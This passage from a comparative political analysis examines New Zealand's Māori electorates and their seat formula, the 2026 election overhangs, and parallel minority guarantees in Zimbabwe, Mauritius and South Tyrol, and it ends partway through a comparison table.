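Māori also voted under worse conditions than other New Zealanders. Pākehā had a secret ballot from 1870, but Māori had to vote by a show of hands or tell an official their choice aloud until the 1938 election. They had no electoral rolls until 1949 and voted on a different day until 1951. Officials blamed these differences on language, literacy and the difficulty of proving identity, according to NZHistory's *A victim of neglect?*.

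The system became more segregated in the 1890s. At first, the few Māori men who individually owned enough property could vote in a European electorate as well as a Māori one. Laws of 1893 and 1896 ended this dual vote, and afterwards only people with one Māori and one European parent could choose between the two. Carroll, whose father was Pākehā, used this exception to hold a European seat from 1893 to 1919. Other Māori could not stand for European seats until parliament changed the law in 1967.

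### A rule that lasted a year

In 1975 a Labour government passed an Act that let anyone of Māori descent choose between the Māori roll and the general roll. Until then, only people with at least half Māori ancestry could vote in the Māori seats, and some who considered themselves Māori could not prove that they qualified. The Act also replaced the fixed quota of four seats with a number that would depend on how many people were on the Māori roll, together with their children, so that Māori and general electorates would have similar populations.

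National won the election later that year and in 1976 fixed the number at four again, before anyone had used the new formula, but it kept the choice of rolls. Koro Wetere, a Labour member, wrote in *Maori Representation* (1981) that the 1976 census had presented the choice so confusingly that some Māori ended up on the general roll by mistake. Canvassers for both parties also encouraged Māori to switch to the general roll, especially in marginal electorates, where their votes could decide the result. Because the number of Māori seats was fixed, joining the Māori roll could not help create another.

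By 1991 there were 126,723 Māori on the general roll, 87,562 on the Māori roll and 72,965 adults on neither. If children and unenrolled adults are divided between the rolls in the same proportion as enrolled voters, each Māori seat represented about 44,000 people and each general seat about 33,000. On that basis the ratio was about 0.75, not 0.31, and five Māori seats would have been roughly fair.

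### Why there was no breakdown

The fixed number of seats protected Māori representation while the Māori population shrank, but limited it once that population was growing faster than the rest of the country's. The arrangement was unfair to Māori for decades, but it never threatened the constitution.

The most important reason is probably that Māori were a small minority. A proportional share in 1966 would have been six of the 80 seats instead of four. Two more members could have decided a close election, and Labour had depended on the Māori seats for its majority from 1946 to 1949 and from 1957 to 1960. But Māori could not have governed alone with any number of seats close to their share of the population. Pākehā therefore had little reason to fear the seats or to overthrow the system to get rid of them. Settlers had been far more worried about Māori votes in the 1850s, when the two populations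 were nearly equal.

Māori also had little power to force a change. They didn't control an army, as indigenous Fijians did, or have a foreign guarantor, as Turkish Cypriots had in Turkey. Many had looked for self-government outside parliament instead. In the 1890s the Kotahitanga ("unity") movement set up a separate Māori parliament, which the government never recognised. The lack of a crisis is therefore weak evidence that Māori accepted their share of seats.

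Māori did value the seats themselves, however, so they complained that there were too few. The number was also easy to change because an ordinary law set it, whereas nobody could lawfully amend the quota in Cyprus. Māori could hope that a sympathetic government would let the number rise, and Labour's 1975 Act would have done so if enough of them had joined the Māori roll. But National could undo the reform just as easily.

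### The Royal Commission and the campaign to keep the seats

The Royal Commission on the Electoral System (1986) recommended that New Zealand replace first-past-the-post elections with mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). Under MMP, voters choose a local member and a party, and members from party lists bring each party's share of seats close to its share of the party vote. The commission advised abolishing the Māori seats if the country adopted MMP.

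It reasoned that separate seats had isolated Māori voters. General members did not answer to them, Labour could take them for granted and National had given up on them. Under MMP a Māori vote would count towards a party's total wherever the voter lived, so every party would have a reason to compete for it and to put Māori candidates high on its list.

National Party politicians later cited the Royal Commission's advice to support abolishing the Māori seats, but that advice came with conditions. No Right Turn's *What the Royal Commission really said about the Maori seats* (2007), a blog post that defends the seats, points out that the commission wanted to keep them if first-past-the-post survived. Under MMP, it would have exempted parties primarily representing Māori interests from the 4 percent vote threshold for list seats. It also called for wide consultation with Māori about their constitutional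 position, and considered this even more urgent if the seats were abolished. The commission recognised that Māori had come to regard the seats as the main expression of their standing under the treaty, although parliament had not created them for that purpose.

Most Māori wanted to keep the seats. In 1988 a majority of parliament's electoral law committee recommended keeping them, and its chairman said that all but one of the Māori submissions had asked for this, as Riddell reported in *Call to retain Maori seats in Parliament*. After voters backed MMP in a first referendum in 1992, the government's bill to introduce it left out the Māori seats. Māori leaders met at Tūrangawaewae, a Māori meeting ground in the Waikato region, and organised a campaign to restore them. John Wallace, who had chaired the commission, attended and complained that none of the speeches mentioned the extra Māori members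 that party lists could bring. He also doubted that Māori opinion was as close to unanimous as the government believed.

The campaign succeeded. In 1993 the National government put the seats back into the bill and tied their number to Māori enrolment, much as Labour had done in 1975 before National fixed it at four in 1976. The government also dropped the proposed exemption for Māori parties. Voters approved MMP in a second referendum in November 1993, and support was somewhat higher among Māori than among voters on the general roll.

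## New Zealand since 1993: Māori seats tied to enrolment

The number of Māori seats, which had been four since 1868, rose to five at the first MMP election in 1996, six in 1999 and seven in 2002. Te Ara attributes the rise to more people registering on the Māori roll. According to Kiwiblog's *General roll gains a little* (2018), the share of enrolled Māori on that roll grew from just under half at the start of the 1997 period for changing rolls to 57.6 percent by the end of the 2006 period. The number of seats has stayed at seven since 2002, although about a million New Zealanders now have Māori ancestry.

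### From a choice of roll to a number of seats

Under the Electoral Act 1993, the government statistician calculates the number of Māori seats after each census. Stats NZ's *The mathematics of electorate allocation in New Zealand* (2019) sets out the method. The statistician multiplies the number of people of Māori descent in the census, including children and unenrolled adults, by the share of enrolled Māori voters who are on the Māori roll. The result is the Māori electoral population, and everybody else belongs to the general electoral population.

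The South Island has 16 general electorates by law, whatever its population. The South Island quota is the island's general electoral population divided by 16. The number of Māori seats is the Māori electoral population divided by this quota and rounded to the nearest whole number, with exact halves rounded down. The statistician uses the same quota to set the number of general electorates in the North Island, so all electorates have roughly equal populations.

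The table shows the calculations for the two latest reviews. The 2025 review used the 2023 census and the electoral rolls of April 2024. Its results are in Stats NZ's *Report of the Government Statistician to the Representation Commission* (2025), and the number of people of Māori descent is in Stats NZ's *Data sources and imputation for Māori descent in the 2023 Census* (2024). The 51.6 percent is the Māori electoral population divided by the number of people of Māori descent.

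| | 2018 census | 2023 census |
|---|---|---|
| People of Māori descent | 896,567 | 1,009,590 |
| Share of enrolled Māori on the Māori roll | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Māori electoral population | 473,077 | 520,569 |
| South Island quota | 65,458 | 70,037 |
| Māori electoral population divided by quota | 7.23 | 7.43 |
| Māori seats | 7 | 7 |
| People per Māori seat | 67,582 | 74,367 |

Māori came close to an eighth seat in 2025. An eighth seat required a Māori electoral population of at least 525,278, just over seven and a half times the quota. The statistician found 4,709 fewer. Around 2,500 voters moving from the general roll to the Māori roll would have been enough, because each would have added about 1.8 people to the Māori electoral population under the formula.

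That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the census. With the same split between the rolls, another 9,100 people of Māori descent would also have produced an eighth seat. Stats NZ received completed census forms for only 72 percent of the people it counted as being of Māori descent for electoral purposes. It filled most of the gaps using earlier censuses, birth records and the electoral roll. For 16,779 people it had no such information and copied the answer of someone with similar characteristics. These methods probably made the count more accurate, but nobody can be sure that the true figure was below the threshold.

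Two changes explain why the number of Māori seats has not risen with the Māori population. The share of Māori voters on the Māori roll has fallen from 57.6 percent in 2006. If it had stayed at that level, there would have been eight seats after the 2023 census. The quota also rose as the South Island's general population grew. At the 2018 quota, the 2023 Māori electoral population would have given 7.95 seats, which rounds to eight.

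Tying the number of Māori seats to enrolment has removed most of the old under-representation. The Māori electoral population is 10.4 percent of the total and has seven of the 71 electorates. Its representation ratio, the share of seats divided by the share of population, is 0.95, compared with about 0.75 in 1991. Rounding accounts for the remaining gap.

This indexed quota is unusual because it depends on which roll members of the community choose as well as on how many members there are. If every Māori voter chose the Māori roll, there would be about 16 Māori seats, according to The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026). The number would more than double partly because Māori leaving the general roll in the South Island would lower the population quota for each seat. If nobody chose the Māori roll, there would be no Māori seats. Māori can therefore give up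 separate representation one voter at a time, without anyone deciding for them that it has served its purpose.

### An eighth seat, and a bill to delay it

Until 2023, Māori voters could change rolls only during a four-month period every five years or so. Now they can change at almost any time except the three months before an election (Electoral Commission, *How are electoral boundaries decided?*). By August 2026 almost 310,000 voters were on the Māori roll, 54,000 more than the number of Māori on the general roll. This 55 to 45 split was the widest since 2013 (Rātana, *There are more Māori on the Māori roll than ever*, 2026).

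New voters account for much of the shift. Of the 60,736 people of Māori descent who enrolled for the first time between April 2023 and August 2026, 62 percent chose the Māori roll. Voters who changed rolls over the same period also favoured it. Te Ao Māori News' *More than half of Māori voters now on Māori electoral roll* (2026) reported that switching has been about even more recently, with slightly more people leaving the Māori roll than joining it between April and June 2026. With 55 percent on the Māori roll, the formula would give about 7.9 seats using the 2023 census and quota, so there would be eight Māori seats.

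The 2026 election had seven Māori seats because the calculation used the rolls of April 2024. Under the existing law, the next review would follow a census in 2028. The Representation Commission's *Proposed Electorates 2025* (2025) includes projected populations for 2029, which work out at 7.51 Māori seats, just enough to round up to eight. The commission warns against treating these projections as predictions of the number of seats. They are based on assumptions about births, deaths and migration, so they leave out the recent movement towards the Māori roll.

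In 2026 the government introduced a bill to review boundaries every two parliamentary terms instead of after each five-yearly census, with the first review delayed until 2032. It said this was because New Zealand is replacing the traditional census with annual data, mostly from administrative records. Te Pāti Māori, a party that campaigns mainly for the Māori seats, objected that there were already enough people for an eighth Māori seat. Its co-leader Rawiri Waititi expected nine or ten by 2032. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties wanted Māori electorates adjusted more often, before every election.

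The bill treats both kinds of electorate alike, but the delay would hurt Māori more. On the commission's projections, the North Island would also gain a general electorate by 2029, but missing one seat out of 49 matters much less than missing one out of eight. If 55 percent of Māori voters stay on the Māori roll, each of the seven Māori electorates would have about 85,000 people in 2029, compared with about 75,000 in the average general electorate. An indexed quota is effectively fixed until someone recalculates it, and here the government of the day would have chosen the date.

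The New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill* (2026), as reported back by the justice committee, would take effect on 1 January 2030. In August, according to Parliament's record of the bill's progress, it still needed its committee stage, third reading and royal assent. Bills that parliament has not passed before an election lapse unless the next parliament revives them. The delay therefore depends on the new parliament, unless the old one passed the bill.

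### Why the seats usually cost other parties nothing

Under MMP the party vote decides each party's share of the usual 120 seats, if the party wins at least 5 percent of that vote or at least one electorate, as The Spinoff explains. A party entitled to 36 seats that wins 20 electorates gets another 16 members from its list. If it wins 21 electorates, it gets 15 from the list. Labour therefore gets no extra seat in parliament when it wins a Māori electorate, and no other party loses one.

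This removed National's old reason for keeping the number at four, because an extra Māori seat now normally just replaces a list seat. Labour also lost its hold on Māori voters for a time when New Zealand First, a populist party led by Winston Peters, won all five Māori electorates in 1996.

The exception is an overhang, which occurs when a party wins more electorates than its party vote entitles it to. The party keeps the extra seats, as the political scientist Lara Greaves explains in The Spinoff's *How the Māori seats could hold the key to this election*, and parliament grows to make room for them. Other parties keep the same number of seats, but each has a smaller share of the total. A small party whose supporters are concentrated on one roll is especially likely to cause an overhang, and Te Pāti Māori had caused several overhangs of one or two seats before 2026.

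### What a simple majority could do

Parliament can change some provisions of the Electoral Act only with the votes of three-quarters of its members or a majority in a referendum. According to the ACE Project, these "reserved provisions" include the independence of the boundary commission, the rule that electorates may differ from their quota by no more than 5 percent, and a redistribution after every five-yearly census. The government may therefore have needed opposition votes for its new timetable. But the section that creates the Māori electorates is not a reserved provision, so a simple majority in Parliament could abolish them.

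The Green Party considers it unbalanced to entrench the general electorates but not the Māori ones. In January 2026 it announced a bill by its MP Hūhana Lyndon to entrench the Māori seats as well. Passing it would take 75 percent of parliament, according to The Spinoff's *The Māori seats explained*. That is 98 votes in the parliament elected in November, whereas abolishing the seats would take 66. New Zealand First supported a similar bill at its first reading in the late 2010s, but announced in February 2026 that it would campaign for a referendum on abolishing the seats.

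Coalition bargaining has partly protected the seats where the law does not. National went into the 2008 election planning to abolish them, then shelved the plan in return for support from the Māori Party (now Te Pāti Māori). This protection depends on which small parties a government needs. In 2023 National formed a government with New Zealand First and the right-wing ACT party, both of which have criticised separate treatment of Māori.

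### Arguments for abolition and retention

Opponents of the seats say everyone should vote on the same terms. Peters called the seats "a separate franchise based on race". Since 1993 it has been hard to argue that Māori votes count for more, because a voter on the Māori roll has one candidate vote and one party vote like everyone else, and Māori electorates have slightly more people than general ones. The remaining objection is the principle that the law should not offer some citizens a choice of rolls because of their ancestry.

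Critics also argue that the seats have outlived their purpose, since the property test that once kept most Māori from voting disappeared long ago. The parliament elected in 2023 had 33 members of Māori descent, the most ever. They made up 27 percent of its 123 members, though The Spinoff puts the share at about a third. People of Māori descent are about 20 percent of the population, so they were over-represented by this measure. Most of the 33 did not hold Māori seats.

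Supporters reply that descent does not show whom a member represents. Peters and David Seymour, the leader of ACT, both have Māori ancestry and are presumably among the 33, yet they want to abolish the seats that most Māori voters have chosen to use. Members for Māori electorates need the votes of people on the Māori roll and can lose their seats if they ignore those voters, whereas a Māori politician high on a party list depends mainly on the party.

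The seats also allow an independent Māori party to sit in parliament. Te Pāti Māori's party vote in 2026 was worth one seat, but because it was far below the 5 percent threshold, the party would have had none without winning an electorate. The Royal Commission proposed abolishing the seats and exempting Māori parties from the threshold, so abolishing the seats now without the exemption would carry out only half of its proposal.

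Many supporters base their case on the Treaty of Waitangi, which they read as promising a partnership between Māori and the Crown. Te Pāti Māori goes further, saying that the Crown would have no authority to govern without the seats. That is hard to reconcile with history, since the treaty does not mention parliamentary seats and the Crown governed for 27 years before creating any. A more modest and stronger argument is that, given what the seats have come to mean to Māori, removing them without Māori consent would break an understanding, even if it broke no written promise.

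A referendum would not provide that consent, because Māori are less than a fifth of the population and could lose even if they voted overwhelmingly to keep the seats.

### The election of November 2026

Te Pāti Māori asked voters only for their candidate vote, leaving its supporters free to give their party vote to Labour or the Greens. In August, The Spinoff's *Is Te Pāti Māori’s candidate-only strategy risking our whole electoral system?* examined whether the resulting overhang could decide who governed. It also reported a warning that National might get an "accidental" overhang if its party vote collapsed but it kept its electorates.

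On 7 November 2026, Te Pāti Māori won five electorates when its party vote entitled it to one seat, and National won 40 when its 28.35 percent of the party vote entitled it to 34. This produced a parliament of 130 seats, the largest in the country's history, according to *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026). Labour won slightly more of the party vote than National but four fewer seats.

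| | Seats from the party vote | Overhang seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, ACT and New Zealand First | 59 | 6 | 65 |
| Labour, Greens and Te Pāti Māori | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| All parties | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Needed for a majority | 61 | | 66 |

Each overhang hurt the other side's chances of a majority. With National's six extra seats but not Te Pāti Māori's four, parliament would have had 126 members, and the governing coalition's 65 would have been a majority. With neither overhang, Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori could have reached 61 of 120 seats with the support of Opportunity, a centrist party. In the actual parliament, those four parties have 65 seats, one short of a majority. These calculations assume that people would have voted the same way under other rules, which is doubtful because the overhang was part of Te Pāti Māori's strategy.

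Seymour responded by suggesting a binding referendum in November 2027 on abolishing the Māori seats, in time for the 2029 election. Oliver reported in *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum* (2026) that Seymour said ACT might well push for this in coalition talks. Seymour called the seats the "proximal cause" of the overhang but conceded that abolishing them would not entirely solve the problem. Te Pāti Māori accused ACT of distracting attention from the right's own botched overhang campaign. Chris Bishop, a senior National politician who lost his seat, harshly criticised Te Pāti Māori but warned his own party against "gaming the system".

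National had the larger overhang, which came entirely from general electorates. Parliament could address overhangs directly, for example by adding list seats until every party had its proper share. That would remove the advantage of a candidate-only campaign without affecting who may vote on the Māori roll.

### Who would lose from abolition?

National might be among the losers if the Māori seats were abolished. The Māori roll takes voters who mostly favour the left out of the general electorates, and abolition would put them back. In *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, the pollster David Farrar (2026) worked seat by seat from the provisional results and estimated that National would probably lose nine electorates and perhaps four more. In Northland, for example, its 21-point lead would become a 5-point deficit, and in Rotorua a 17-point lead would become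 a 9-point deficit.

The final count had already given two of the nine, Hamilton East and Wairarapa, to Labour. Losing the other seven would have left National with 33 electorates and one list seat, the 34 seats its party vote entitled it to. Abolition would have reduced its seats in parliament by six, however many more electorates it lost. ACT and New Zealand First rely much more on their lists and had less to lose, which may help explain why they are keener on abolition.

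Farrar's estimate is rough because it keeps the present boundaries, although abolition would require new ones, and assumes that Māori voters would turn out and choose candidates much as they do now. It is still useful evidence against the belief that the seats only help the left. Farrar is a long-standing National supporter, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate. He also noted that abolition would remove both overhangs.

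The coalition's failure to win a majority makes a referendum less likely. According to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), National, ACT and New Zealand First had a two-seat majority on the preliminary count but ended one seat short. They would need at least one more vote to pass a law setting up a binding referendum. ACT's bill to put the principles of the treaty to a referendum failed in April 2025, when every other party voted against it.

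Prime Minister Christopher Luxon repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity during the campaign. On 29 November he met its leader, Qiulae Wong, for talks that The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026) described as an effort to keep his coalition in power. With four parties involved, a new government was unlikely before the new year, according to Oliver's *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (2026).

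## Zimbabwe, Mauritius and South Tyrol: an expiry date, an old census and a regular recount

New Zealand had a fixed number of Māori seats for more than a century before it adopted a formula. Three other places dealt with population change in different ways. Zimbabwe's constitution protected seats for whites for seven years. Mauritius still adjusts its election results using a census from 1972. South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of Italy, divides public jobs according to a count it repeats about every ten years.

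### Zimbabwe: twenty seats, protected for seven years

Rhodesia's white government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule, and a long guerrilla war followed. In 1979 an elected black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, took office under a constitution that gave whites 28 of the 100 seats in the lower house. Changing its most important clauses required 78 votes, so the white members could block such changes on their own. That September Britain convened talks between the two sides in the war at Lancaster House in London. Lord Carrington, who chaired the talks, told them that a British envoy in Africa had heard criticism of this blocking power.

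The conference report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), sets out the agreed terms. Whites would have 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly and 10 of the 40 in the Senate. They would elect their House members on a separate roll, which also included Asian voters and voters of mixed descent. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the House could change these provisions. After that, 70 votes would be enough, as for most of the constitution. The Senate could only delay an amendment by 180 days.

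The expiry date therefore applied to the special protection, and the seats could have continued indefinitely. Until 1987 a single white member could block an amendment abolishing them. After that, blocking one would take 31 votes, and whites had 20.

Zimbabwe had just over 200,000 whites in 1980, about 3 percent of the population, so their representation ratio was nearly 7. About half had left by 1987, which pushed the ratio above 10. In the 1985 election, about 1,700 people voted per white seat and 36,000 per other seat, so a vote on the white roll had about 21 times the weight. These ratios are by far the highest in these cases, yet the white members could not pass or stop an ordinary bill.

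Ian Smith, the prime minister who had declared independence in 1965, led the party that won all 20 seats in 1980. More than half of its members left in 1982 to sit as independents, and many of them partly supported Robert Mugabe's government. In 1985, white voters gave Smith's party 15 seats and a more conciliatory group four. Smith told the Los Angeles Times (*Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites’ Role*) that the white members "could never influence government" but could point out white concerns to it. By then the House had suspended him for calling Zimbabwe's planned sanctions against South Africa "stupid".

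The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe ready to end reserved seats for whites* explained that Mugabe's party wanted the seats gone partly because it had to accept them in 1979, and partly because whites kept electing Smith's supporters. In mid-1987, soon after the seven years were up, the government announced that it would abolish the seats. It needed 70 votes to do so and held 67 seats.

The House passed the amendment that August. Four white independents supplied the last votes the government needed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status*. Smith's party, by then led by Mark Partridge, accepted the loss of the seats but abstained in the final vote. Its main objection was that the other 80 members of the House would choose people to fill the 20 vacancies and the 10 white Senate seats until the next election, so Mugabe's party could decide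 the outcome. The amendment took effect on 21 September 1987, according to the *Constitution of Zimbabwe* (2005).

Many of the white members who supported the government kept a place in parliament under this arrangement, while Smith and his colleagues lost theirs. Critics had predicted that some independents would vote for abolition because they expected to be chosen again. Several had joined Mugabe's party by the end of the year, which fits the prediction but does not prove that anyone made a deal.

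Whites could still vote but could no longer choose their own members. The white roll had about 34,000 valid votes in 1985, compared with 2.9 million on the common roll, so whites voting together could not expect to win a seat. Few protested, and many of those who had stayed ran farms and businesses and considered the seats outdated.

Parliament also lost most of its remaining opposition in December 1987, when the main black opposition party agreed to merge with Mugabe's, leaving the ruling party with nearly every seat. Zimbabwe had lawfully ended a racial privilege, but when a single chamber of 150 members replaced the two houses in 1990, the president, rather than the voters, chose 20 of them, either directly or by appointing them as provincial governors.

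### Mauritius: correcting the result with a census from 1972

Mauritius elects 62 members of parliament. Twenty constituencies on the main island choose three each, and the smaller island of Rodrigues chooses two. Each voter has as many votes as their constituency has seats, which often gives one alliance a landslide. Muslim leaders began to press for guaranteed representation after no Muslim candidate won in 1948. The compromise became known as the best loser system because it awards up to eight extra seats to losing candidates.

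The constitution recognises four communities: Hindus, Muslims, Sino-Mauritians and the General Population. The last is a residual category for everyone else, mainly Creoles and people of European descent. Candidates must declare their community, but voters don't have to, and everyone in a constituency votes on the same roll. After the election, the Electoral Supervisory Commission fills the extra seats as follows:

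1. It divides each community's 1972 population by the number of seats the community has won, plus one. The result is the number of people per seat the community would have if it received the next one.
2. The community with the highest figure gets the seat, provided that one of its defeated party candidates is available. The seat goes to the one who won the largest share of the vote in their constituency, whatever their party.
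3. The commission updates the totals and repeats the calculation until it has filled four seats.
4. It uses up to four more seats to restore the balance between parties. If three of the seats filled so far went to candidates from outside the winning party, for example, that party gets three of the remaining four, if it has suitable candidates. Further rules cover any seats left over.

The table shows the calculation for the first extra seat, using rounded census figures and an invented election result.

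| Community | Population in 1972 | Seats won (invented) | People per seat if given one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindus | 428,000 | 38 | 10,974 |
| General Population | 261,000 | 14 | 17,400 |
| Muslims | 137,000 | 9 | 13,700 |
| Sino-Mauritians | 24,000 | 1 | 12,000 |

The General Population gets this seat. Its figure then falls to 16,313, 15,353 and 14,500, but each of these is above the Muslims' 13,700, so it also gets the next three seats.

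The actual allocation in November 2024 had the same outcome. One alliance won all 60 seats on the main island and a Rodrigues party won the other two, according to International IDEA. The commission then appointed four best losers, all from the General Population. Two were from Rodrigues and two from the defeated governing alliance, which had won no seats. The General Population must have won no more than 17 of the 62 elected seats for the formula to give it all four best-loser seats. Its share of the 1972 population would have entitled it to 19.

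The commission left the other four seats empty because the winning alliance had no defeated candidates on the main island to receive them. The best losers also gave parliament an opposition, as they had after similar landslides in 1982 and 1995. The rule was meant to balance communities, but it has sometimes had more effect on the balance between parties.

The formula originally used the latest census. After 1972 Mauritius stopped asking people about their community, and parliament fixed the formula to that year's figures. The country has since gained several hundred thousand people and has no official data on how the communities' shares have changed.

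Members of Rezistans ek Alternativ, a small left-wing party, took the issue to the UN Human Rights Committee after officials rejected their nominations in 2005 because they would not declare a community. In *Narrain v Mauritius* (2012), the committee found that requiring candidates to declare a community without up-to-date population figures appeared arbitrary and violated their right to stand for election. It told Mauritius to update the 1972 figures and to reconsider whether it still needed a communal system. The committee did not rule that every such system was unlawful. A new census question might have answered its objection, but would have reopened the argument over numbers.

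In 2014 the Mauritian parliament adopted a temporary workaround, letting candidates decline to declare a community at that year's election only. The government presented this as a step towards a broader reform that would add some proportional representation and eventually absorb the best loser system, according to *The Electoral Reform That Never Was* (2026) in the newspaper L'Express. That reform "exists only in archives", the newspaper wrote, and the duty to declare came back into force.

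Rezistans ek Alternativ joined the alliance that won in 2024, and the new government took up the question again. In December 2025 it invited the public to submit proposals by the end of January, the Embassy of Japan in Mauritius reported. One option, proposed by former prime minister Paul Bérenger, would make the declaration optional but keep the 1972 figures. Candidates who declined to make it could still win ordinary seats but could not become best losers, according to the Mauritius Times.

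The Mauritius Times' *Political Representation and BLS* (2026) reports that the cabinet agreed on 24 April 2026 to go ahead with two bills. One would separate candidacy from ethnic classification, and the other would set up a commission to review the constitution. ConstitutionNet's *The Republic of Mauritius Takes Another Look at Its Constitution* criticises handling electoral and constitutional reform separately. It argues that the best loser system cannot work without candidates' declarations of community, so removing the declaration before agreeing on a replacement for the system could leave minorities under-represented.

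Proportional representation is the obvious replacement because it would prevent a 60 to 0 result without classifying anyone. But it would not guarantee seats for a small community whose members were spread across several parties or ranked low on party lists. Rama Sithanen, a former finance minister who has worked on several reform plans, opposes another temporary exemption. But he warns in *Electoral reform in Mauritius must focus on key issues* (2026) that no electoral system in a plural society is neutral.

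### South Tyrol: jobs divided by declared language

Italy annexed South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War. Mussolini's government banned German-language schools and encouraged Italians to settle there. The autonomy Italy granted in 1948 disappointed German speakers because it placed them in a larger region where Italian speakers could outvote them. In 1961, separatists blew up power lines. A new autonomy statute in 1972 moved most powers to the province. It also provided for dividing public jobs among speakers of German, Italian and Ladin, a Romance language of the Dolomite valleys.

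The detailed rules date from 1976. The former senator Oskar Peterlini told stol.it, a local news site, that state jobs had until then been almost entirely closed to German speakers. He said that the quota shocked Italian speakers and could have been introduced more gently.

The size of each group comes from an anonymous count of Italian citizens who live in the province. *Volkszählung 2001* (2002), published by the provincial statistics office, ASTAT, explains that the count was meant to take place every ten years. The latest one came 13 years after the previous one. *Südtirol Autonomieentwicklung 2021*, the Austrian Foreign Ministry's report to Austria's parliament, gives the result and the changes since 2011. The last two columns apply these shares to a hypothetical 1,000 public posts.

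| Group | 2011 count | 2024 count | Posts per 1,000, 2011 | Posts per 1,000, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 69.41% | 68.61% | 694 | 686 |
| Italian | 26.06% | 26.98% | 261 | 270 |
| Ladin | 4.53% | 4.41% | 45 | 44 |

Nine posts in every thousand would pass to Italian speakers, a change small enough for the province to make gradually as people retire. The same percentages guide how some public money is divided.

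An applicant for a public job must separately declare a language group under their own name, and they compete for that group's share of the posts. Whichever group they choose, they must also pass a language examination, so German speakers have to know Italian and Italian speakers have to know German.

The quota does not apply to the provincial assembly, although one seat is guaranteed to Ladin speakers. Italian speakers won only five of the 35 seats in 2023, a representation ratio of about 0.53, partly because few of them voted. Other rules give them a place in the provincial government. In May 2026, Italy's parliament completed a reform that made those rules more flexible. The reform also requires the regional assemblies' consent to future changes that would affect established standards of autonomy.

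### People who fit no group

Anyone who belongs to none of the three groups must still "affiliate" with one of them. The count has no category for a child of a German-speaking mother and an Italian-speaking father, or for an Italian citizen who grew up speaking Albanian. It also excludes foreigners, who make up about 11 percent of the population. ASTAT (2025) uses a separate sample survey to study multilingual families and newer language communities, which the official count does not record.

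Some people have refused to declare a group, including Alexander Langer, a Green politician who campaigned for cooperation between the groups. In 1995 officials barred him from standing for mayor of Bolzano, the provincial capital, because he had not made a declaration. He was an example of the people Stojanovic found at the margins of corporate systems, though his exclusion followed from a refusal on principle.

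Others can choose strategically. Suppose 69 posts are reserved for German speakers and attract 80 applicants, while 27 posts for Italian speakers attract 200. An Italian speaker with good German would have a much better chance of a job by declaring as a German speaker. The examination cannot prevent this, because it tests knowledge of a language rather than group membership. Instead, the law delays changes of declaration. People can change a declaration only after five years, and the change takes effect two years later. Nobody knows how many people declare strategically, since the choice is free and there is no independent record of anyone's "real" group.

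The temptation also exists in practice. Unemployment in South Tyrol was 1.9 percent in 2025, and many German and Ladin speakers have better options than a government job. The customs service and the tax agency have struggled most to find German-speaking applicants. According to stol.it, a new rule lets the Italian state depart from the quota in such cases, but only to hire bilingual staff on temporary contracts, and only after a joint committee has confirmed the shortage. The Schützenbund, a traditionalist German-speaking association, objected that officials could routinely claim shortages to get round the quota, stol.it also reported.

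So a quota can match the population exactly and still be impossible to fill. Leaving posts empty would harm everyone who uses the service, but giving them to Italian speakers would weaken the guarantee.

Support for the system remains broad but uneven. In a survey reported by stol.it, 72 percent of German speakers, 73 percent of Ladin speakers and 53 percent of Italian speakers agreed that the quota contributes significantly to peaceful coexistence. Carlà, Engl and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomiereport Südtirol 2025*, describe another reason for the system's stability. The detailed rules are negotiated by a commission that gives equal weight to the state and the province, and to the two largest language groups. An ordinary majority in Rome cannot override those rules. The effect of the recount is hard to separate from the effects of this bargaining, the province's wealth and Austria's continuing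 interest.

### What each rule bought and cost

Both sides could accept the time limit on Zimbabwe's white seats in 1979. Whites were certain of a voice in parliament during the transition, and a government that resented their seats could wait instead of breaking the constitution. It probably also helped that the 20 white members could not block the government's laws, which gave Mugabe little reason to hurry. In return, whites gave up any say in what came next. The agreement set a date after which the seats could be abolished but no rule for replacing them, so the ruling party decided what replaced them.

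By keeping the 1972 figures, Mauritius has avoided a dispute over the size of each community, as Lebanon does by not holding a census. The old figures matter far less in Mauritius, because they affect at most eight of 70 seats. If a community had grown from 16 to 19 percent of the population, its proportional share of the whole chamber would have risen by about two seats. The greater burden is on candidates, who must accept an official identity so that the commission can compare them with the 1972 population.

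South Tyrol's recount keeps the quota close to the population and spreads each adjustment over many jobs. It has not yet been tested by a large shift, since no group's share moved by even one percentage point between the last two counts. The drawback is that people must place themselves in one of three groups to compete for a public job. Māori face less pressure under New Zealand's formula, which is also indexed, because they can use the general roll instead.

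## Why some fixed shares break down: the cases compared

Together, the seven countries have tried at least twelve guarantees, because Lebanon, Fiji and New Zealand each replaced one with another. Five are still in force.

| Guarantee | Share promised | Group's share of population, start and end | Rule for updating | Who held armed force | Outside guarantor | Years lasted | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
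| Lebanon, 1943–89 | Christians: 6 of every 11 seats | 50–58% in 1932; very likely under half by 1975 | None, but a simple majority could change it | Army under a Maronite president; later, militias | None | 46 | Deputies of both religions, after a war |
| Lebanon since 1989 | Christians: half the seats | Unknown; about 32% now | None | Army and Hezbollah; Syria until 2005 | Syria, informally, until 2005 | 37 so far | In force |
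| Cyprus, 1960–63 | Turkish Cypriots: 30% of seats | 18%; about the same | None, and amendment banned | Rival paramilitaries; Greek, Turkish and British troops | Greece, Turkey and Britain | 3 | Greek Cypriot authorities, after Turkish Cypriots left under disputed circumstances |
| Fiji, seats of 1970 | Indigenous Fijians: 22 of 52 | 42%; 46% | None | Army, almost all indigenous | None | 17 | Indigenous soldiers |
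| Fiji, seats of 1990 | Indigenous Fijians: 37 of 70 | 46%; 51% | None | Same army | None | 7 | Parliament, unanimously |
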